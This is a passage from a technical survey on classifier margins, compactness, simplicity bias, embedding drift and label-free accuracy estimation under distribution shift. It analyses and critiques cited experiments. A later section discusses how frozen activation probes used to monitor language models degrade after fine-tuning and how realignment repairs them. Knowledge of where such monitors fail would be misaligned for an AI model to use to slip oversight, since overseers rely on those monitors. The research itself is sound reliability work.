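where γ is the margin divided by the typical length of an input. Doubling the margin that a classifier has to achieve doubles this minimum reliance. Unlike the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the result can hold when both environments supply equally many images, provided the class cue is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one.

The theorem covers linear classifiers whose inputs have far more coordinates than there are training images. A head trained on ResNet-50's embedding of ImageNet has only 2,048 input coordinates and more than a million training images. The encoder has ample capacity to memorise those images, but the proof doesn't extend to it.

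### Simplicity bias

The arguments so far depend on training finding wide margins. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks often fail to find them because training settles on the simplest feature that separates the classes. They built datasets in which one coordinate separates the classes at a single threshold. In every other coordinate the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes several thresholds. A classifier that combined all d coordinates would have an input margin that grows with √d.

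Networks trained on these data used the simple coordinate alone. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values between images, the networks' ability to rank one class above the other dropped to chance. Shuffling all the other coordinates at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Similarly, on images that stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 car or truck, several standard networks, including ResNet-50, relied only on the digit, although a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In another test, the simple coordinate was enough for only 95% accuracy and the banded ones for 100%, but the networks still reached only about 95%.

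This diagnosis nearly reverses the one from geometric skew, because here a wider margin would require more features and make the classifier more robust. The two are compatible because geometric skew concerns a head on fixed embeddings, while Shah and colleagues trained whole networks. They also trained networks on attacked images. These networks combined several simple features, which widened the margins somewhat, but they still did not use the complex ones.

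In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such evidence of simplicity bias comes from semi-synthetic data, where features are easy to define. They give a general definition of a feature and show that the bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer, which are still much simpler than modern encoders.

In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in ordinary images. They measured input margins separately for coarse and fine patterns and found that margins are small only along patterns the network uses. In CIFAR-10, the patterns used include fine ones that people barely notice. Networks trained on the original images did badly on copies with the fine patterns removed. Networks trained on the copies were 89.7% accurate on both versions, compared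 with 93.0% for a network trained and tested on the originals. Removing a feature from the training data can therefore stop a network from depending on it, but an engineer has to know which feature to remove.

### Uniform margins instead of wide ones

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, take the case against wide margins furthest. Their model resembles the bird example, except that every input has noise. An input is x = (Bz, y, δ), where y is the class, z equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, and δ is Gaussian noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 inputs of 300 coordinates each, with B = 10. It fitted the training data perfectly but classified less than 40% of the test data correctly, which is worse than guessing.

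They prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the spurious cue than on the class cue if the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, B is large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates. This can happen with fewer coordinates than training inputs, a case that Wald and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

Puli and colleagues propose giving all training inputs the same score in favour of their class instead of making the smallest score as large as possible. With d coordinates and n > d training inputs, this gives n equations in d unknowns. Using only the class cue solves them, and because the noise is random, there is almost surely no other solution at that score. They therefore designed losses that penalise scores above some level. Below, s is the score in favour of the true class, ℓ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)) is the ordinary loss and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

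- **σ-damp** uses ℓ( s(1 − σ(s/T)) ), which is lowest at s ≈ 1.28T and rises again beyond it.
- **σ-stitch** uses ℓ(s) up to a threshold u and ℓ(2u − s) above it.
- **Marg-log** adds λ log(1 + s²) to ℓ(s).
- **Spectral decoupling**, which other researchers had proposed for different reasons, adds λs².

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which the label "toxic" correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. Two of the rival methods, JTT and CNC, first train an ordinary network to guess which inputs belong to a minority. JTT then gives those inputs more weight, and CNC pulls together embeddings of inputs that have the same class but different guessed groups. Results in the first three columns are for settings chosen with group labels on validation data, and those in the last three are for settings chosen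 with only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Civil-Comments | CelebA, no groups | Waterbirds, no groups | Civil-Comments, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
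| Marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All four losses beat ordinary training in every column, which is good evidence that pushing scores higher and higher can hurt minority groups. The size of the gain is less certain, because the two runs of ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and changing only the learning rate and weight penalty moved its accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that good settings work by keeping scores from growing.

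The theorem explains less of these gains than it appears to. In the bird example, both heads already give every training image the same margin, 1.67 under one head and 1 under the other. The three weights have to meet only two distinct conditions, so requiring equal margins doesn't single out the class cue. Among the heads that give every training image a margin of exactly 1, the shortest is again (5, 3, 6)/14. The networks in the experiments also have more weights than training inputs, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform-margin solution is then no longer unique and that something else has to select among the solutions.

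Choosing settings without group labels also requires the class cue to be perfectly reliable. If it is, the network with the best validation accuracy must rely mainly on that cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression, there can be a trade-off between reducing reliance on a spurious feature and reducing test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. In such cases, choosing by validation accuracy would select the wrong model.

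Uniform margins are also a kind of compactness. If all images of a class get the same score, their embeddings don't vary in the direction the head uses, as under neural collapse. Puli and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against wide margins but not against compact classes.

### Keeping subgroups apart within a class

Complete compactness has its own cost for minorities. Supervised contrastive loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same embedding, so sleeping, jumping and rarely photographed cats all end up at one point. *The Details Matter* (2022) changes the loss to prevent this:

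L = α L_attract + (1 − α) L_repel

L_attract still pulls images of a class together and away from other classes. For an image a with an altered copy a′, the new term is

L_repel = −log [ exp(z_a·z_a′/τ) / Σ_{p∈P(a)} exp(z_a·z_p/τ) ]

where P(a) again contains the other images of the class. The term rewards similarity between an image and its own copy, and penalises similarity to other members of its class. It needs no subgroup labels. *The Details Matter* argues that common subgroups then form tight clusters while rare, distinctive ones stay further out, and its plots of CIFAR-100 embeddings fit this description.

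The new loss improved worst-group robustness by up to 2.5 points, and the gain came from using the embedding to recover rare subgroups. Clustering can supply labels for unannotated subgroups, and a method that protects the worst group can train on those labels. The result shows that the looser embedding makes subgroups easier to find, but it doesn't establish that a frozen classifier with looser classes would be more stable by itself.

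The same work reports accuracy gains of up to 4.0 points across nine tasks. Its error bound for the original classes falls as subgroups of different classes move apart, but rises if subgroups of the same class are too far apart. This agrees with the earlier finding that a compactness penalty worked better with some slack.

### Retraining the head

If the encoder already represents the right features, the problem is in the head and is much easier to fix. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by training ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested each network on birds with their usual mix of backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

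| Training images | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of training images, a new linear head trained on balanced data could recover the harder feature nearly as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched the class, the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head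 still did well if the harder feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck, as in the images Shah and colleagues had used. Their evidence for extreme simplicity bias therefore comes from an unusually hard case.

The remedy, called deep feature reweighting, freezes the encoder and trains a new head on a small set in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it matches or beats more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. They recommend training the head on held-out images rather than reusing training images.

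The bird example shows why held-out images matter. Repeating the old minority image in training leaves the maximum-margin head at (5, 3, 6)/14, because the image has the same private noise each time. A held-out waterbird on land lies at (1, −3, 0) in the first three coordinates. If its own noise is negligible, adding it to the training images changes the maximum-margin head to (1, 0, 0). The new head classifies waterbirds correctly on either background, but its margin falls from 1.67 to 1.

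Retraining the last layer can only reweight what the embedding contains, so it can't restore details lost to collapse. It also requires knowing the spurious correlation and having images that break it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data. They found that it can raise accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

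## How far does a shift move inputs relative to the margin?

Even a margin based on the right features protects a prediction only if the shift moves the embedding by less than that margin. That distance depends on the encoder, which may turn a small change in an image into a large change in its embedding, or barely change the embedding when the image changes a lot.

### From embedding margin to input margin

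An encoder f is L-Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

If an embedding stretches distances by at most a factor of L, an image with an embedding margin of g must change by at least g/L to reach a boundary. An embedding margin of 2 with L = 100 therefore guarantees an input margin of only 0.02. L can easily be this large, since seven layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 can together stretch them by a factor of up to 128. Scaling up the embedding doesn't help, because it multiplies g and L by the same factor.

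A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 per value moves the image a total distance of about 0.43, more than 20 times the guaranteed margin of 0.02. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, found that this noise lowered an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy only from 92.73% to 92.63%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even this nearly harmless noise, let alone blur or snow.

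The guarantee is weak partly because L is the largest stretch for any image and direction, and most stretch less. Noise also spreads its length over thousands of directions. Along any single direction, including the one straight to the boundary, noise of 2/255 typically moves the image by 0.008. If the boundary were flat and 0.02 away, this noise would cross it in about 0.5% of cases, and noise of 16/255 would cross it in about 37%. A shift of length 0.43 aimed straight at the boundary would always cross it.

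Real shifts lie between these extremes. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured how much the input margin varies with direction. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 coordinates, in which the classes differed along only one direction. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 within a three-dimensional space perpendicular to it.

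On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had small margins along coarse patterns and much larger ones along fine patterns. CIFAR-10 networks also rely on fine patterns. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed these by keeping only the coarser half of the frequencies in each dimension, a DenseNet's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 27.45%. No single number g/L can describe the robustness of a network that tolerates weak noise but loses most of its accuracy when fine detail is removed.

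### Losses that enlarge the input margin

A loss can target the input margin directly. Since nobody can compute this margin exactly for a deep network, Elsayed and colleagues approximate it by treating the class scores as linear near the image. For true class y and rival j,

estimated margin = (f_y − f_j) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖

The numerator is the true class's lead, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can reduce that lead. Suppose the embedding margin is 2 and the difference between the two weight vectors has length 3, so the lead is 6. If the encoder stretched changes towards the boundary by the full factor of 100 near this image, the rate would be 300 and the estimate 6/300 = 0.02. If it stretched them by only a factor of 10, the rate would be 30 and the estimate 0.2. The estimate can be much more realistic than g/L, but it isn't a guarantee, because the rate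 may change on the way to the boundary.

The loss penalises each training image by max(0, γ − estimated margin), where γ is the desired margin. A hidden layer's margin is computed the same way, with the layer's output in place of the image. Hidden-layer margins can grow just by rescaling the layer's output, but the input margin can't, because the images have a fixed scale.

Elsayed and colleagues tested the margin loss on images altered by an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. On MNIST images altered to fool a different network, the best margin-trained network was 90% accurate, compared with 67% for one trained with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, under a one-step attack on the network being tested, the margin-trained network was 44% accurate and the cross-entropy network 33%, although both were about 78% accurate on clean images. Enlarging margins at all the chosen layers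 worked better than enlarging the input margin alone. The loss also helped when training labels were wrong, when training sets were small, and when MNIST images had Gaussian noise.

These results show that a loss can increase the distance an attack has to move an input without lowering clean accuracy. They are weaker evidence about blur or a change of style, which may move images much further in directions the loss didn't protect. Gains against attacks don't always carry over to other problems. In the same study, adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, improved resistance to attacks but didn't help with wrong labels or small training sets.

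### When embedding margins track input margins

Within a single network, images far from a boundary in the embedding may or may not also be far from it in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the raw score gap and the input margin rank all images in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size, some threshold on the score gap separates the images whose predicted class an attack of that size can change from the rest.

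Ngnawé and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For 30 of 32 networks trained to resist attacks, τ was at least 0.68, so the margins agreed on at least 84% of pairs. The two exceptions, at 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods that the paper lists as maximising input margins. Two networks are too few to show that such training weakens the link between the margins, but they are a reason not to assume that the link holds under a different loss.

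A small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure consistency. Suppose L = 100 and two images have input margins of 0.1 and 0.2. Their embedding margins can be at most 10 and 20, so they could be 8 and 3, which reverses the order of the input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a stricter condition, that the encoder stretches distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in directions that lead to a boundary. In support, they found that an image's input margin correlates with how far the nearest successful attack moves its embedding, and that this distance correlates with the score gap.

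Complete neural collapse would destroy the correspondence, because all images of a class would have the same embedding and so the same embedding margin, even though some would still be much closer than others to a boundary in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the information about input margins lies in how far each embedding departs from its class mean, which is the variation compactness removes. They also found that the embedding can retain this information even when the score gap doesn't reflect it. For the two exceptions, a small network trained to estimate input margins from the embedding raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

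Consistency concerns the ranking of images within one network, so it doesn't show which of two networks is more robust. A CIFAR-100 network with a τ of 0.83 classified 19% of images correctly under attack, while the CIFAR-10 network with a τ of 0.43 classified 64% correctly. The datasets differ in difficulty, but τ didn't depend on accuracy under attack among the CIFAR-10 networks either. These measurements all used ordinary test images, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave shifted images to future work.

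### Compactness combined with noise

Nguyen and colleagues designed a loss that controls margins and displacements together. It adds three main terms to cross-entropy. Writing μ_c for the mean embedding of class c, z for the embedding of a clean image of that class and z̃ for the embedding of its noisy copy, the terms penalise the following:

- **Compactness:** any distance ‖z − μ_c‖ above a limit δ_v.
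- **Margin:** any class mean μ_c that lies less than δ_d from a boundary, or on the wrong side of one.
- **Noise:** any distance ‖z̃ − μ_c‖ above the same limit δ_v.

Suppose δ_v = 1, δ_d = 3, and training brings all three terms to zero. Every training embedding, clean or noisy, is then within 1 of its class mean, and every mean is at least 3 from the nearest boundary. All these embeddings are therefore in the correct region and at least 2 from its boundary, although noise may still move an embedding by up to 2 within its cluster.

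Using both a margin term and a compactness term avoids the scale problem. Nguyen and colleagues prove that rescaling the embedding could satisfy either term alone without changing any prediction, but it can't satisfy both.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels. For the networks trained with noise, the training level was about 15/255. Stability training pulls the embedding of each noisy image towards that of the clean original.

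| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.73 | 87.73 | 64.93 | 50.32 |
| Noisy images only | 89.64 | 89.99 | 89.81 | 87.92 |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.48 | 91.15 | 90.06 | 89.04 |
| Stability training | 91.13 | 91.26 | 89.12 | 84.62 |
| Compactness, margin and noise terms | 92.67 | 92.61 | 91.15 | 89.42 |

At a noise level of 16/255, the full method beats ordinary training by 26.2 points, but adding noisy images to the training set accounts for 25.1 of them. The compactness and margin terms add about one point, and a similar amount on clean images. In a separate comparison without the noise term, compactness alone gave 93.43%, the margin term alone 92.25%, and the two together 94.01%. So the terms complement each other, but that comparison doesn't show which of them protects against noise.

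Corruptions that the networks hadn't trained on are a better test of the geometric terms. Nguyen and colleagues trained another network on photographs of dry, wet and icy roads, again with Gaussian noise as the only corruption. When they shrank the test photographs to a third of their resolution and enlarged them again, which resembles blur, the full method reached 95.8% and stability training 96.1%, compared with 92.4% for ordinary training and 91.8% for training on clean and noisy images. When they covered random patches, the full method reached 94.1%, ordinary training 89.9% and stability training 81.0%.

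Noise training alone didn't help with either corruption, so the full method's gains probably come from its extra terms. But the test set had only about 380 photographs, and the gain over ordinary training at low resolution was about 13 more photographs classified correctly. We also can't tell from these accuracies whether the margins widened or the displacements shrank.

### Drift in the embeddings of language models

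Embeddings can also move when the inputs stay the same. A company may train a small classifier to flag toxic online comments using a language model's embeddings. If the company then updates the language model but keeps the same classifier, every comment gets a new embedding while the decision boundary stays where it was.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated distribution shift using 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic. They took embeddings from two Qwen language models, scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on them. They then altered the test embeddings by an amount σ and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher for toxicity than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance).

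For σ below 0.01, the ROC-AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.02, it fell from about 0.85 to about 0.50. But the head's average confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched only that average could easily miss the failure. The head made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

In the main form of drift that Sahoo and colleagues tested, σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31 degrees. They describe it as a drift of about 1 degree, which would make the classifier extremely fragile. According to their appendix, σ in this test is the standard deviation of independent noise in every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. It is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns a vector of length 1 by about arctan 0.60 ≈ 31 degrees. Scaling the result back to length 1 doesn't change the angle. The 1-degree figure is correct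 only for another form of drift they tested, which adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding.

| σ | Length of independent noise | Angle it causes | Largest angle from a fixed vector of length σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | 0.6° |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | 1.1° |
| 0.15 | 4.49 | 77° | 8.6° |

The noise is also large compared with the natural variation between comments. Before training the head, Sahoo and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. For vectors of length 1 with 896 coordinates, the root mean square of these standard deviations is at most 1/√896 ≈ 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of the typical spread. If the comments have similar embeddings, the spread is smaller and the noise is relatively larger.

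Their theoretical explanation doesn't account for a collapse to chance. They estimate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02, so the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 0.6 times a typical score. Noise of that size would change the sign of a typical score in only about 5% of cases.

The fixed-vector result is even harder to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same constant to every score from a linear head. This can ruin accuracy by pushing all scores to one side of the threshold, but it doesn't change their order, which is all ROC-AUC depends on. Rescaling the shifted embeddings to length 1 hardly changes the order either, because they all have nearly the same length. Yet the study reports ROC-AUC values of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 at the largest drift for every form of drift it tested. Something other than the drift it describes probably contributed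 to the collapse.

The study also compares class separation in the two language models, with silhouette scores of 0.245 for the base model and 0.198 for the instruction-tuned one. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the tuned model's lower score to training it to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one has 4 billion, so the difference could equally come from size. The comparison also doesn't show that better separation protects a classifier. At the largest drift, ROC-AUC fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the tuned one. If both ended near chance, the larger percentage drop mostly reflects a higher starting point.

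### Real model updates

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift, and list the size of that drift as an open question. Other researchers have tested frozen heads on models that had actually changed. These heads, usually called probes, use a language model's internal activations to predict a property of its input or behaviour.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, has little effect on frozen probes, but fine-tuning a small part of the model often makes them unreliable. Fine-tuning affects some probes much more than others.

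Much of this damage occurs because the embeddings move together while the head stays fixed. In the cat and dog example, suppose an update rotates all embeddings anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The cats move to (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), and the dogs to (3, 4) and (4, 3). Compactness, the Fisher ratio and the silhouette score do not change, but all four points now lie above the horizontal boundary, so the old head classifies every dog as a cat. A head trained on the rotated embeddings would classify all four points correctly.

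*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* likewise concludes that the monitored signal usually survives an update and that realigning the activations, which requires no labels, sometimes repairs the probe with little effort. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids part of the problem by describing each input using the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of examples. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these angles, and the paper's probes withstood updates better than ordinary ones.

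Refitting a probe may recover only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could mean that some information disappeared or that a simple probe could no longer read it. Longer training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, though after realignment they could again read the information the model still stored.

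These scores show the effects of drift but not its length. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures length as the distance between a model's mean activation on a set of prompts before fine-tuning and its mean activation on the same prompts afterward. The paper's training method usually kept this mean closer to the original than standard fine-tuning did. But a distance between means can miss large displacements. If half of the activations moved 5 units in one direction and the other half moved 5 units in the opposite direction, the mean wouldn't change. The distance also doesn't depend on where any classifier's boundary lies.

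### Displacement towards the boundary

To judge whether a shift will change a prediction, one needs to know how far the embedding moves along the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Let m_j be an embedding's distance to the boundary with rival class j, and let Δz be the change that the shift causes. The movement towards that boundary is

n_j = −(w_y − w_j)·Δz / ‖w_y − w_j‖

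A correct prediction changes when n_j exceeds m_j for at least one rival class. The pairing bound from margin theory uses the full length of Δz in place of n_j. The bound is still valid, but it can greatly overstate the risk of a changed prediction, since a long move parallel to the boundary has an n_j of 0.

Both quantities are easy to measure for corruptions. One runs the clean and corrupted images through the same network, and n_j is the distance to the boundary before the corruption minus the signed distance after it. For a real model update, one also runs the same inputs through the old and new encoders. Style changes have no natural pairs of inputs, so one can only compare the distributions of signed distances in the two domains. The distance from a shifted embedding to its nearest boundary can be measured without labels, and some methods use it to predict accuracy under shift.

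Training with a new loss changes the encoder as well as the head, so it can change both the margins and how far a shift moves embeddings. Suppose ordinary training gives a typical margin of 3, and blur moves a typical embedding 2 units towards the boundary, or 67% of the way. A loss that rewards separation raises the margin to 6, but the same blur now moves the embedding 5 units, or 83% of the way. If the blur had moved it only 3 units, the figure would have fallen to 50%.

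Errors come from the images for which the ratio n_j/m_j exceeds 1, and two networks with the same median ratio can differ widely in how many such images they have. Kornblith and colleagues trained cosine softmax networks that had more separated classes and a lower corruption error than ordinary softmax networks. Computing the ratio for each image in ImageNet-C would show whether the lower error came from wider margins, smaller movements towards the boundary, or both.

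## Does separation cause accuracy under shift or only accompany it?

When blur or noise lowers a classifier's accuracy, its classes usually move closer together in the embedding. This pattern is regular enough that researchers use separation to estimate accuracy on unlabeled shifted images. But increasing the separation might not prevent the loss of accuracy.

### Dispersion and compactness scores

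Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, run m unlabelled images through a frozen network and group them by predicted class. If group j contains m_j images with mean embedding μ_j, the overall mean is μ̄ and there are k classes, the two scores are

dispersion = log [ Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ̄‖² / (k − 1) ]

compactness = −log [ Σ_j Σ_{i in group j} ‖z_i − μ_j‖² / (m − k) ]

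These are the between-class and within-class scatters, adjusted for the number of classes and computed from predicted labels. For the two cats and two dogs, dispersion is log 49 ≈ 3.89 and compactness is −log(2/2) = 0.

Xie and colleagues trained three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50) on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Each combination of corruption type and strength gave one test set of 10,000 images, for a total of 95 sets for each CIFAR dataset and 75 for TinyImageNet. For each network, they fitted a straight line relating dispersion to error. The average R² of these fits was 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.962 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.970 on TinyImageNet-C. The dispersion score still worked well with only 50 images from a test set.

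Compactness had little relation to error in the one case plotted, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C. One possible reason is that the score measures absolute distances. If a corruption makes images look more alike and halves every distance in the embedding, dispersion falls by log 4 ≈ 1.39 and compactness rises by the same amount. The classes then count as more compact even though they are no better separated relative to their spread. So spread relative to the gap between classes could still matter.

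The distance between training and shifted embeddings was also misleading. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings. Two corrupted test sets lay at nearly equal Fréchet distances from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network was 61.06% accurate on one and 46.99% on the other. One would expect this if some of the displacement runs parallel to the boundaries.

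### Why the correlation is not a test of training

Each of those fitted lines describes a single trained network, whose weights and boundaries stay the same while the corruption varies. A high R² therefore means that corruptions which bring the predicted classes closer together also reduce accuracy more. It doesn't show that another network trained to have more separated classes would lose less accuracy.

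The raw score can't even compare two networks. The tenfold rescaling used earlier adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to dispersion without changing any prediction.

Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the link. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is at most 0.5/(1 + Δ/4), where Δ measures the distance between the classes relative to their spread. The bound is 25% at Δ = 4 and 12.5% at Δ = 12. But the Bayes error is the error of the best possible classifier on those embeddings, and a frozen head can do far worse. If the cat and dog embeddings swap places, Δ and the dispersion score stay the same while the head mislabels every image.

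Attacks produce something close to this swap. Xie and colleagues fitted a line to CIFAR-10-C and used it to predict the error on attacked images. Its mean squared error was 1.359, the worst of five label-free methods; the others ranged from 0.847 to 0.933. If error rates are expressed as fractions, this is a typical miss of about 1.17, more than the full range from 0% to 100%, so the line probably predicted error rates below zero. Plots of the embeddings suggest that the line failed because the attack moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart.

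Forming the groups from true labels reduced the mean squared error to 0.483. On corrupted images, true labels made almost no difference, presumably because the network still recognised enough of each class for its groups to be roughly right. The dispersion score is therefore useful when damage blurs classes together but unreliable when it moves images cleanly from one class to another.

### Newer label-free estimators

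Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, estimate accuracy from class scores instead of distances between class means. Their method, MaNo, turns each image's scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then averages the fourth powers of these proportions over all images and classes and takes the fourth root. The result is high when most images have one dominant class. The researchers interpret a high result as a sign that embeddings lie far from the boundaries, which relies on the cluster assumption.

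The usual softmax can assign very high confidence to a network's wrong predictions. When predictions are uncertain on average, MaNo replaces the exponential e^q with 1 + q + q²/2. For a score of 5, this gives 18.5 instead of 148, so a single inflated score dominates less.

The table gives the R² between each estimate and true accuracy, averaged over the same three kinds of network. DomainNet, Office-Home and PACS contain changes in style.

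| Shifted images | Average confidence | Dispersion | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.916 | 0.972 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 0.727 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.981 | 0.939 | 0.993 |
| PACS | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.431 | 0.854 |
| DomainNet | 0.671 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

In this comparison, dispersion barely predicts accuracy under changes of style. The paper that introduced it reported much higher values, 0.855 on PACS and 0.853 on Office-Home. The two papers give almost identical figures for the rival methods, so the difference must come from the dispersion score. The earlier paper normalised its embeddings for this test, which may explain the gap. If so, the relation between separation and accuracy under a change of style depends heavily on how one measures separation.

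*MANO* proves that the MaNo score decreases as a type of average entropy increases, so the score measures how confident the predictions are. A network that confidently places shifted images in the wrong clusters would still get a high score.

Later work tries to make such estimates more reliable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class. In one test on the two rarest classes, this reduced the average error of a standard confidence correction from 9.8 to 4.4 points, though another method had an error of 3.2 points without the per-class adjustment. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) uses methods for estimating class proportions to estimate accuracy. It found that a supposedly more reliable estimate of those proportions did not improve the accuracy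 estimate when the input distribution changed.

A more basic difficulty is that unlabelled data aren't enough to determine why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most estimators rely on strong assumptions about the cause of a shift, commonly that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. It considers cases where the population changes and data quality worsens at the same time.

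### Geometry measured before the shift

Testing whether separation protects a classifier requires measuring it before the shift and comparing several networks. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) does this by linking each embedding to nearby embeddings of its own class and computing two properties of the resulting graph. Networks and training checkpoints with lower "spectral complexity" and higher average curvature were more accurate on corrupted images. This is better evidence than dispersion because it predicts accuracy under shift from embeddings of unshifted images. But checkpoints with different geometry also differ in other ways, including how long they trained, that could also explain their accuracy.

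Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained five types of network with many settings. Some networks had nearly identical accuracy on their training classes but differed markedly in accuracy when a new head had to classify new classes. Lower values of either of two properties of the training classes' embeddings predicted worse transfer. These were effective dimension D, which is roughly the number of directions that matter for classification in which a class varies, and utility Ψ.

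Their formula for separability makes this result more interesting. Let N be the smallest number of random dimensions in which P classes remain linearly separable at least half the time, so a low N means well-separated classes. With R as the effective radius of a class,

N = P·D / [ Ψ(1 + 1/R²) ]

Halving the dimension D halves N and halving the utility Ψ doubles it, so a network with half of both would be just as separable by this measure. Chou and colleagues' findings would nevertheless predict worse transfer for that network, so their markers don't capture only the degree of separation. Their evidence also concerns new classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) likewise examines new classes, and links failed transfer to wider clusters among them.

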